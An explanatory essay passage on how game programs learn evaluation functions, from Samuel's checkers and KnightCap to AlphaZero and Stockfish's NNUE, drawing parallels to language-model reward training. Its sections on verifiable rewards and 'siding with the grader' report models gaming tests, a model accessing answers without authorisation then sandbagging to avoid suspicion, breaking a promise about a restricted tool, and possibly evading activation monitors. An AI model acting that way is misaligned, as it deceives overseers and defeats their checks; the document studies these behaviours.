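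Finally, Alpha ignored small values of delta, so it credited a spectacular capture to the position just before the capture instead of the quiet moves that had prepared it. Samuel let the program widen the gap between the positions it compared until delta was large enough to use. He admitted that this could sometimes assign the credit too far back.

In a second series of 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first. These records aren't strictly comparable, since Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often in the second series, partly because of a programming error. But the weights did stabilize, although learning was somewhat slower at the start.

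After 28 games, the program still had not learned how to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner. Piece advantage stays the same throughout most of that ending, so the fixed term gives no guidance about how to make progress, while a correction based on the final result would.

### Temporal-difference learning

In 1988, Richard Sutton turned Samuel's idea into a general method called temporal-difference learning, which adjusts earlier predictions towards later ones, and finally towards the result. *KnightCap* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 1999) explains how it applies to games.

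Let V(xₜ) be the program's prediction of the result at position xₜ, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. The temporal difference is

dₜ = V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ),

except that the actual result replaces the prediction at the end of the game. If V is a weighted sum of features, the method changes each feature's weight w to

w + α Σₜ fₜ(dₜ + λdₜ₊₁ + λ²dₜ₊₂ + …),

where fₜ is the feature's value at position xₜ and α sets the size of the step. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a surprise has an effect.

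Suppose the evaluation has only one feature, mobility, with a weight of 0.05. In three successive positions, the program has 4, 10 and 8 more legal moves than its opponent, so it predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. It then loses, which counts as −1. The temporal differences are +0.3, −0.1 and −1.4. The table shows the correction to each prediction before multiplying by the feature and α.

| Position | Prediction | Correction, λ = 0 | Correction, λ = 0.7 | Correction, λ = 1 |
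|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | +0.3 | −0.46 | −1.2 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.08 | −1.5 |
| Third | 0.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

With λ = 0, each prediction moves towards the next one, and only the last moves directly towards the loss. With λ = 1, every prediction moves towards the result, because the differences add up to the result minus the prediction. At λ = 0.7, the sum for the weight is 4 × (−0.46) + 10 × (−1.08) + 8 × (−1.4), or about −23.8. Multiplying this by α = 0.001 gives a change that lowers the weight from 0.05 to about 0.026, so mobility will raise the program's predictions much less next time.

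Even with λ = 0, the loss spreads back to earlier positions over many games. The next time the program reaches a position that leads to one like the third, the later prediction will be lower and will pull the earlier one down.

Using the game's result also removes the flaw in Samuel's footnote. A program that predicts 0.4 in every position has no differences to correct until the game ends, but then it is off by 0.6 for a win, 0.4 for a draw or 1.4 for a loss. No constant prediction can be correct for both wins and losses. The programmer no longer has to set the value of a piece by hand, because the program learns it from how the piece helps predict who wins.

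Learning can fail even with an accurate anchor. The method provably converges to weights close to the best available if the evaluation is a weighted sum and the play doesn't depend on the weights. But a game program normally chooses its moves with the evaluation it is learning, so every change in the weights also changes which positions come up, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### TD-Gammon and backgammon's dice

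The method's major early success was TD-Gammon, Tesauro's second approach to backgammon. Unlike his comparison-trained network, it started from scratch, played several hundred thousand games against itself, and became competitive with the best human players. The original version scored the position after each legal play and chose the play with the best score, without searching further ahead.

Other researchers tried to repeat the backgammon result in Othello, Go and chess, but by 1999 the results had been disappointing. Baxter and colleagues list several reasons why backgammon was unusually suitable. Games were quick to play. The value of a position usually changes smoothly as pieces move, which makes it easier for a network to approximate. A program could also compete with people without searching deeply, perhaps because the dice make it hard for people to search deeply too.

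The dice also varied the training games. A deterministic chess program that plays itself from the opening position with the same weights will repeat the same game. In backgammon, different rolls force the program into positions it would otherwise avoid, including some it wrongly rates as bad, and it learns from how they turn out. Without some source of variety, a program that underrates a good plan may never try it and so never correct the mistake.

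### KnightCap's human opponents

Baxter and colleagues' chess program, KnightCap, got its variety from other players. Chess needs a search, so they changed the method to compare the positions at the end of the best line found by each search, since the scores of those positions determine the move. They set all of KnightCap's weights to zero except the piece values and let it play people and other programs on a free internet chess server.

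Before learning, KnightCap was rated about 1650, an average club player's level. After 308 games in three days, it was rated 2150, comparable to a human master. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 50 points, so a 500-point gain was far too large to be luck. Two repetitions produced similar improvements, although one took nearly twice as many games, partly because of a memory shortage. The learned weights also seemed 50 to 100 points better than a set the programmers had chosen by hand.

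The researchers then used self-play to train another version from the same starting weights. After 600 games, nearly twice as many as the version trained on the internet had needed, it scored 11% in 100 games against that version, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points.

KnightCap played chess, which has no dice, so many of its self-play games were nearly the same. They were also unlike games between people of similar strength, because both sides evaluated only material. If neither side knows how to attack an exposed king, leaving the king exposed does no harm, and the program can't learn from the results to protect it. A stronger opponent can force KnightCap into bad positions that it misjudges and then exploit their weaknesses. The server also helped because its users preferred opponents of about their own strength, so KnightCap met better players as it improved.

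KnightCap's failure with self-play was probably due more to the lack of variety in its games than to self-play itself. Donald Beal and Martin Smith trained a chess program by self-play with some random moves, and within 2,000 games it learned sensible values for the pieces. Smith (2000) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* that these values did at least as well in matches as the textbook ones. The method also worked in shogi, which has no standard piece values to copy. But piece values are easier to learn than KnightCap's subtler features. AlphaZero later learned chess to a far higher standard by self-play alone, though researchers have found in Go that self-play can leave blind spots.

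KnightCap's starting weights also affected how quickly it improved. When the researchers gave every feature the value of a pawn, its rating started at about 1250 and rose only 300 points in more than 1,000 games. With sensible piece values, small changes in the other weights could change its choice between positions with equal material, so it could quickly learn from the effects of those changes.

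KnightCap had the same problem with blunders as Samuel's program. If an opponent made a terrible move, KnightCap's score jumped, and the unmodified method would have taught it to rate the earlier position higher. It might have learned to set traps that only weak players fall into. The researchers therefore ignored any rise in the score after an opponent's move that KnightCap had not predicted, but kept every fall. In a later experiment, they ignored such rises only if the opponent had the lower rating, because predicting a stronger player's mistakes is useful.

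This repair weakens the link to the final result. Suppose the score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 after the opponent blunders, and KnightCap goes on to win. With λ = 1, the first prediction would normally move up by 0.9 to match the result, but with the jump removed it moves up by only 0.2. The programmers accepted some pessimism because they didn't trust wins that depended on the opponent's mistakes.

The same problem arises when a language model learns from people's approval. If a rater overlooks an error, the model gets a higher reward than a more careful rater would have given. KnightCap could detect a suspicious gain because its search had predicted a better reply from the opponent. Similarly, a designer could discount approval that a more careful check doesn't support, but only where such a check exists.

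### Learned weights against expert tuning

KnightCap's learned weights beat hand-chosen ones that had not taken years to develop, so the result is weak evidence of how learning compares with the best manual tuning. Chinook, the checkers program that won the man-machine world championship, provided a harder test because Jonathan Schaeffer's team had tuned its weights by hand over about five years. When the team later used temporal-difference learning to set the weights, the program played about as well as it had with the hand-tuned ones.

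That is impressive for a method that needs no expert, but people had still chosen the features, and learning couldn't add missing ones. KnightCap's search also limited it, and faster programs that looked further ahead routinely beat it decisively. The researchers doubted that adjusting its evaluation could make up for this, since the evaluation would have to recognise tactics without looking ahead.

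### Fitting weights to finished games

A simpler method skips the intermediate predictions. A programmer collects a large number of positions from finished games and labels each with the result, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The program converts its score s for each position, in hundredths of a pawn, into an expected result

p = 1/(1 + 10^(−Ks/400)),

where K is a constant that matches the scale of the scores to the results. The programmer then looks for the weights that make p agree best with the labels. This is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting outcomes such as wins and losses. Michael Buro used logistic regression for his Othello program Logistello, which beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. Chess programmers often use a version that minimises the squared error and call it Texel's tuning method, after Peter Österlund's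 program Texel.

If K is 1, a lead of one pawn gives p = 0.64. Suppose the collection contains 1,000 positions that the program scores at +1, but their average result is only 0.55, so the program overrates them. If most of them have a white bishop shut in behind its own pawns, lowering the value of such bishops will reduce the error. The fit makes this correction even if nobody has noticed the bishops, provided the evaluation has a feature for them.

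Slater used the same information in his 1950 tables of master games, and Baxter and colleagues show that temporal-difference learning with λ = 1 also reduces the squared error between prediction and result. The practical difference is that the games are already finished, so the programmer can try thousands of sets of weights on the same positions without playing any new games. This takes far less computing time than testing each set in matches.

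But a feature that accompanies winning doesn't necessarily cause it. Good players give up a rook for an attack mainly when the attack works, so their games may make losing a rook look less harmful than it is. A program tuned on those games could undervalue rooks and sacrifice them in the wrong positions. Slater's mobility statistics had the same problem. Once the program plays with the new weights, it will lose the games in which the sacrifice was wrong, and the programmer can add those games to the collection. Game results keep exposing such errors as long as the programmer keeps collecting new games.

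### Automatically checked answers

Developers of language models now use a similar source of correction. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer checks each answer and rewards it if it passes. The check may compare a number to the known solution, run tests on code, or verify every step of a formal proof. Unlike a reward model, the check doesn't give extra credit for length or confidence, so it removes many of the biases that reward models learn from raters.

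A common training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25, and the simplest version reinforces each passing answer with a weight of 0.75. Every step in a passing answer gets the same credit, whether it helped or not. This is cruder than temporal-difference learning, which can give each position in a game its own correction.

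How well the check guides training depends on what passing it guarantees. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but the formal statement may not express what the mathematician wanted to know. Tests show that code gives the right output in the cases they cover, but they usually don't show how it behaves in other cases, whether another programmer could maintain it, or whether the model got the right output by solving the problem.

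Suppose that one of the 4 passing answers solves the problem and the other three use a shortcut that passes the tests without solving it. The check gives all four the same reward, so the combined push towards the shortcut is three times as strong as the push towards solving the problem. If a problem is too hard for the model, every passing answer may be a shortcut, in which case training encourages only shortcuts. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that adding easier problems reduced cheating. It is also a reason to match problems to a model's ability, as the chess server's users did for KnightCap.

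Models do learn to satisfy tests in this way. METR saw it in frontier models in 2025, and every unmonitored run on Wong and colleagues' original problems ended in cheating. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely using unintended ways to score well, including gaming the tests and playing down problems in their work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a case in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

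More training on the same tests can't correct a shortcut that already gets the highest possible score. A trick that always wins at chess is good chess, but when a coding model finds a trick that always passes its tests, someone has to improve the tests. The model may then learn to get around the new ones.

### Siding with the grader

A model can learn a particular shortcut, such as skipping difficult tests, without any idea what tests are for. It can also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A simulated boat that circles to collect points is hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it has no concept of reward. A coding model that rejects a shortcut only because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

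In that last case the output is what the developer wanted, so inspecting it can't reveal the difference. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by changing what models believed about their graders. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training.

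The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it learned the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must be influencing the model. Comparing opposed copies helps because a model might start using a style simply after reading a lot about it, and that effect would be about the same in both copies and mostly cancel out.

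They used neutral style choices, such as the type of quotation marks, so that neither option was better in itself. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the articles set users against the developer or a fictional EU law, the preference changed little between versions. So the models had not simply become more responsive to anyone with authority.

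The same thing happened when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't complete the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
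| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If developers had tested only the late version that believed in an honest grader, it would have looked more trustworthy than either early version, even though its good behaviour depended on a belief that could change. Højmark and colleagues caution that the articles probably made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than before the extra training. This effect changes the individual percentages more than the difference between the copies.

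The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy favoured. Redwood Research had trained another version of the same model to hack rewards. On one style choice, that version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

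The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show why the effect was absent in Olmo, but it suggests that training on checked answers doesn't always lead to reward-seeking.

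Measuring it will probably get harder. Højmark and colleagues saw models choose the user's preference because the models thought the conflict was a test and expected graders to reward that choice. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, some models reasoned about oversight so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether the models believed they were being evaluated. Some models also recognised a test of whether they would refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concluded that it rewarded obedience.

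None of this has a counterpart in chess, because a program that optimized only for the final result, and predicted it perfectly, would be an ideal player. A model that predicts its grader perfectly is useful to a developer only where the grader rewards what the developer wants. The usual remedy for a bad proxy is to add training problems on which the proxy and the real goal favor different answers. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader on the new problems will get full marks on those too.

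### Why varied training may make it worse

KnightCap benefited from facing many different opponents. Varied training may help language models in the same way, because a trick that works on one set of tests will fail on most others. It may not stop a model from learning to work out what the grader rewards, since that strategy can succeed on every set.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. If there are 10 kinds, the model can practice a trick that works on only one of them in 1,000 attempts. If there are 1,000 kinds, it can practice that trick in only 10. It can practice a general strategy in all 10,000 attempts either way. More variety therefore weakens narrow tricks relative to the general strategy, but it also weakens narrow skills that the developer wanted the model to learn.

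*Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when starting probability and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so making the strategy ten times rarer multiplies the variety it needs by a roughly constant factor. A low starting probability therefore doesn't offer lasting protection.

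Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces a more general framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The rise in o3 is consistent with this prediction, but a direct test would require comparing similar models trained on more and less varied tasks.

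A trait can spread without causing success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to this kind of training. Roughly, the average level of a trait rises in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the reward. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often. Two pass, and both mention the grader, as does one of the two that fail. The average of trait times reward is 0.5, while the product of their averages is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The covariance is 0.125, so training will make mentions of the grader more common even if they didn't help the answers pass.

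In the paper's simplest experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that correlated with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively with it became rarer, although the reward function was the same in every case. A trait that never appeared couldn't spread. Similarly, fitting an evaluation function to finished games can credit a feature that merely accompanies winning. A chess program with such a feature will eventually lose games because of it, but a language model's harmless-looking habit may never reduce its reward during training, so nothing corrects it before the model is in use.

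The framework suggests that developers could calculate the covariance between a trait and the reward in a sample of answers before training on them, much as Luo and colleagues checked whether opening the wrong drawer scored above average. Developers would have to think of the trait first, and for reward-seeking they would also need a way to detect it in individual answers. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading one model's internal activations found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such monitors could detect reward-seeking, as long as training doesn't teach the model to evade them.

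### Self-play without a scoreboard

A language model can also generate its own training problems, with one copy writing them and another solving them. The supply of problems never runs out, and their difficulty can rise with the model's ability. But this works like self-play in chess only if something outside both copies determines which copy succeeded.

A computer can check solutions to programming problems by running the code, and a proof checker can check formal proofs, so neither copy can change the result. But these checks apply only to the solutions, not to the choice of problems. If the first copy is rewarded for writing problems that the second finds difficult, it may settle on problems that are difficult for pointless reasons, such as very long arithmetic. The second copy would then improve at a skill nobody needs, somewhat as KnightCap's self-play games prepared it for opponents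 who understood only material. Mixing in problems from real users would provide some of the variety that KnightCap got from the chess server.

Essays and advice usually have no such check. A developer can have another copy of the model choose the winner, but that copy is then a reward model that tends to miss the same errors as the copies it judges. In the extreme case, the model judges its own answers, which is circular in the way Samuel's method was, but without his fixed term.

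Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, tried this as a toy project. A small language model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Training never directly rewarded the model for choosing a high number, but it made highly rated answers more common, so the model could raise its reward by writing answers it would later rate highly.

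Zhong ran the experiment 60 times with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, and got a different result each time. Some models wrote that they had feelings, others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and others wrote that their answer was complete and deserved full marks. Samuel's features had also taken turns ranking highest, but the piece count kept directing his program back towards checkers. Zhong's models had no equivalent. Part of their training consisted of questions about a model's own feelings, and nobody yet knows what an equivalent would be for those.

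## Replacing hand-written terms with neural networks

Samuel, the KnightCap team and Schaeffer's Chinook team all had programs that learned weights from play, but people had chosen the features. A neural network can learn the features too, from the bare position. In chess, two designs did this well enough to replace hand-written terms. AlphaZero uses a large, slow network, and Stockfish adopted a small, fast one in 2020.

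### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with random weights and the rules of the game. Its chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Most mark where each type of piece stands, now and in the seven previous positions. The rest hold facts that the rules depend on, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. None of the grids measures material, mobility or king safety.

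The network outputs a probability for every possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the final result. A search uses both. During training, it runs 800 simulations for each move, and each simulation follows a line of play from the current position. At every step, the search favours moves that have a high probability from the network, have scored well on average, and have rarely been tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores that position, and the search includes the score in the averages along the line.

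Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the search spends 600, 150 and 50 simulations on them. Training then moves the probabilities towards 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If v was 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, the error in v is 0.8, and training raises it. The quantity that training minimises is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result, π is the share of simulations that each move received, and p is the probability the network gave it.

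Samuel trained his whole evaluation on search scores, so he needed a fixed piece term to keep it from drifting. AlphaZero learns from the search which moves to look at, but it learns its value estimate v from the final result of each game, so it needs no such term.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games, and then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search suited a neural network because it averages the scores of many positions. A network makes odd errors, which partly cancel when averaged. Minimax instead passes the largest of them up to the top of the tree.

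DeepMind didn't release the program, so volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela.

### NNUE

AlphaZero's network would be far too slow for Stockfish, which depends on searching millions of positions a second. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a faster alternative from shogi, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that runs on ordinary processors and was added to the program's code on August 6, 2020.

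In the first version, each input stood for a king on one square and another piece on another, for example a white king on g1 and a black knight on f5. There are about 41,000 such combinations for each king, but a position contains at most 30 of them. The first layer has 256 weights for each combination and adds up the weights of those present. When a knight moves, one combination disappears and another appears, so the program subtracts 256 numbers and adds 256 instead of adding up to 30 sets from scratch. It recalculates a king's sums only when that king moves. A few small layers turn the sums into a score.

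Hoki and Kaneko's shogi program had also used weights that depended on the king's square, but its score was a plain sum. NNUE's later layers can make the value of one piece depend on all the others. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the network roughly halved the search speed but still made the program stronger.

NNUE also differs from AlphaZero in what it learns to predict. The developers had the program search millions of positions to a moderate depth and trained the network to predict the resulting scores. Those searches at first relied on the hand-written evaluation, so the network initially learned from the formula it was about to replace. It could still surpass the formula, because a searched score reflects forks and captures that the formula misses.

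A programmer can also mix the game's final result into the training target. *sable chess net* describes a small chess program whose target is 90% searched score and 10% result. If the search puts the expected result at 0.62, the target is 0.66 after a win and 0.56 after a loss. The search score varies much less than the result of a single game, and the result adds a little information that the search lacks. The programmer leaves out positions where the best move is a capture, because a network that can't look ahead would only learn to guess at tactics.

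Stockfish's developers later found a better source of training evaluations in Leela. For Stockfish 14, the Leela team supplied billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and the developers combined them with billions of their own. By version 18, according to Stockfish's release announcement, they could train on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them.

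Leela's strongest networks also learn from other networks. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) explains that one series learns by self-play and a second, stronger series learns from the first one's games. Stockfish's network is therefore several steps removed from the final game results that started the process, and it may inherit its teachers' mistakes. The Stockfish developers can accept this risk because every new network still has to win matches on Fishtest.

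### Dropping the old evaluation

The gain was far larger than a typical change produces. Stockfish with the network was about 93 Elo points stronger than Stockfish without it in 60,000 quick games, and 89 points stronger in 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads. In games against version 11, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost.

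The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for three more years. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* records that they hoped to draw on it for further network inputs, but this didn't happen. Stockfish still used it only to score positions where one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. It took up about a quarter of the code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by 2.4, 1.7 and 1.7 points. Fishtest would normally reject a simplification with a loss that large, but the developers decided that the code wasn't worth maintaining and deleted it in July 2023. Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network.

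Stockfish 16.1, the first release without hand-written terms, used a second, smaller network for quick evaluations instead. The program chose between the two networks by counting material, which created the kind of boundary between evaluations that had caused problems for Berliner. Stockfish 19 removed the small network, which had been weak in some positions.

Chess knowledge has since returned as inputs to the network. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People still suggest the inputs, but training determines how much each one counts. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 points, although part of that came from improvements to the search.

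### What +1 means

Chess programs used to report their scores in pawns. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) points out that a one-pawn gain affects the likely result more at some scores than at others. Going from 0 to +1 leaves the other side with a defensible position, going from +1 to +2 usually decides the game, and going from +10 to +11 changes nothing.

Since Stockfish 15.1, an evaluation of +1 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Most of the other games are draws, so the expected score is about 0.75. An evaluation of 0 means equal chances for both sides and an almost certain draw. The developers fit this scale to results from Fishtest, so it describes Stockfish playing Stockfish at one particular speed. A player with a negative evaluation may still beat a weak opponent, according to Stockfish's FAQ.

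The scale needs regular adjustment. In September 2026 the developers refitted it to 2 million recent games, and a position that had shown about +0.78 now shows +1.00 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, 2026). The program plays exactly as before. The scale follows Slater's 1950 interpretation of a score, but uses the program's own games instead of masters' games.

AlphaZero's v is a single number that counts a draw as half a win, so a dead draw and a wild position where either side may win can both score 0. Leela has predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019. In one championship game, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50. The game ended in a draw, but that doesn't settle which program was right.

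### Doing only what was asked

The networks' design makes some of the old faults much less likely, though the gain in Elo doesn't show which faults they removed. Nobody has to guess the value of an open file. A network can learn that a rook's value depends on the pawns around it, which Deep Blue's programmers had to write out as a table. It also learns to predict the same quantity in the middlegame and the endgame, so its score is less likely to jump between them.

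One way to sort the remaining faults is to ask whether each would persist if the network were replaced with an oracle that knows the exact result of every position under perfect play. A fault that would disappear means the network's estimate was wrong, while one that would persist means the program is doing what its designers asked, but people want something more.

Aimless play in won positions continued after neural networks replaced hand-written terms. When every sensible move wins, maximising the expected result does not favour the move that wins soonest. Leela's users complained about this. A contributor to the 2020 discussion *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* wrote that the endgame results were already good and that "the games are just ugly".

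Leela's developers added a third output, which predicts how many plies are left in the game. The search uses it to give a small bonus to shorter games when Leela is winning and to longer games when it is losing. This serves the same purpose as Samuel's "sense of direction", except that Leela has to estimate the distance to the end. The bonus has to stay small for the same reason as Samuel's deduction. Stockfish gets a similar effect when it finds a forced route to a won position in its endgame tables. It reports 200 points minus 0.01 for each ply on the route, so 199.50 means the position is 50 plies away.

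The same thing happened in Go, where the player with more territory wins and the margin doesn't matter. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, would give up points once it was ahead if that made the win slightly safer. This is correct play by the rules, but it annoys people who use a program to study their games, because they want to know which move is worth more points. Ignoring the margin also causes trouble in handicap games, where a program that starts far behind rates every move as almost certainly losing and has little basis for choosing between them.

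KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, therefore predicts the final margin as well as the winner, and adds a small term for the margin to the value of winning. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. One move wins 99% of the time by an average of 1 point, and another wins 98.5% of the time by an average of 12 points.

| Bonus per point of margin | Safer move | Bigger win | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
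| None | 0.980 | 0.970 | Safer move |
| 0.0005 | 0.9805 | 0.976 | Safer move |
| 0.005 | 0.985 | 1.030 | Bigger win |

The largest bonus slightly raises the program's risk of losing. KataGo limits this by letting the bonus level off far from the expected margin, so risking a loss for a huge win gains little. In Deep Blue's endgames, a secondary goal could never outweigh the result. That rule would be of little use in KataGo, because two moves rarely have exactly the same chance of winning.

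Both repairs changed the goal, which more training on wins and losses could not have done. Somebody had to notice that people wanted quick wins or large margins and find a way to measure them. A general AI system would have the same kind of fault if it gave correct but needlessly long answers, or wrote honest fixes that nobody else could maintain.

### Wrong estimates that training leaves in place

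Programs have long misjudged blocked positions, where the side with more pieces has no way through. This is an error of estimation, which a program with an oracle would not make. Deeper search doesn't expose the error, so a network trained on searched scores will tend to copy it. A network trained on final results can learn better because these games end in draws, but they are too rare to influence the weights much. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, that version evaluates blocked positions significantly better than earlier ones. The developers credit refinements to the search and give no figures.

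A neural network failed more thoroughly at Nim. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven piles of matches. They could check the network's evaluations directly because the binary rule described earlier gives the exact result of every position. Its accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones reached 90% with five piles and just over 60% with six, but stayed near 50% with seven, no better than chance. Even so, the seven-pile program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

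Search didn't always help. In one position the piles hold 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 matches, and the only winning move is to take 7 from the largest pile. The network gave a 97.4% probability to taking 8, which loses. These probabilities guide the search, which never chose the winning move. The reported percentages imply that it tried that move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4 million.

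Zhou and Riis attribute the network's poor play in large games of Nim to the form of the rule that determines who is winning. If you cover half a chessboard, you can still get some idea of who is winning from the visible half. If you cover one pile in a large game of Nim, you can infer almost nothing from the others, because one match more or less in the hidden pile can reverse the result. A network that learns by gradually improving rough guesses therefore has nothing to start from, and it then learns from the misleading results of its own poor play.

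Two control experiments support this explanation. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table on the five-pile board. The table chose the best move about twice as often as the network did, but it was no better at telling won positions from lost ones. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain piles, which made taking one match at a time the best strategy. The original network learned this strategy within ten rounds.

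Traces of the problem appear in chess. In a position built to imitate a small game of Nim, Leela's network gave a 50% probability to a losing pawn move, though its search corrected this almost at once. In a real game against Stockfish 12, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining a million positions.

Networks seem able to represent the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) calculates a network's weights directly, without any training, and the resulting network never lost from any of the 448 winning positions of a small three-pile game. But *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that shallow networks of a certain restricted kind can't play perfectly at every board size from the current position alone. The task is much easier if the network also sees the previous position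 and that position was lost for the player who moved from it, because the network only has to undo the change. In Riis's experiment with 20 piles, a network given both positions learned to do this, and a network given one did not. The successful network learned from a million labelled examples, and Riis doesn't claim that self-play would find the same solution.

The latest results come from Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting off part of a rectangular board and the one left with the poisoned corner loses. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on both games and compared their moves with those of an exact solver. They then trained new versions that also learned from the solver's choices.

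| Game | Best moves, self-play only | Best moves, with solver's choices | Flawless games, with solver's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 61% | 95% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47% | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 of 60 |

Without the solver, no version played a flawless game. Adding earlier positions to the input, as Riis had done for Nim, didn't help in Chomp. The version that played flawlessly on the larger Chomp board chose a best move in only 83% of randomly generated positions, probably because good play never reaches most of them.

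Kong and colleagues also found a source of bad training data. In Connect Four, players went on to win 14% of the positions that were theoretically lost for them, because the opponent failed to take advantage. The final result is only as accurate a label for an earlier position as the play that followed was good. Learning from the solver's choices improved the programs' moves but didn't remove these misleading labels, and in the new Connect Four version the share was 17%. For most problems that matter, a designer who had a solver wouldn't need to train a network.

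### Learned judges

Reward designers have also handed evaluation over to neural networks. The reward models described earlier learn from people's comparisons. With AI feedback, a language model compares or grades the answers instead, which is much cheaper than collecting human judgments and lets developers state what they want in ordinary words. A rubric makes these instructions more specific by listing criteria. The language model decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results.

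That sum is close to Shannon's formula, except that a network measures the features. Suppose a rubric for a question about taking two medicines together gives 4 points for the right answer, 3 for explaining how the medicines interact and 2 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist. A wrong answer with an explanation and the advice scores 5, while a short correct answer scores 4. A developer who reads the rubric can find this fault and raise the first weight to 6, or give wrong answers no points. The same fault would be much harder to notice in a judge that returns only an overall score.

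A rubric's structure matters as well as its weights. Shang and colleagues' experiment with two instructions was in effect a rubric with two items, and partial credit for the easier one could keep the model from learning the other.

However, the developer can read only the weights. A network still decides whether the explanation in the medicines example is sound, and it may accept one that is fluent but made up. More detailed criteria narrow the network's task but don't supply knowledge it lacks.

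Recent evidence on judges is mixed. A stronger judge was one of the changes that reduced invented facts in Wong and colleagues' experiments, but their coding model learned to exploit its judge's weaknesses. The video service that graded its recommendation texts with an automated judge still needed a trial with users.

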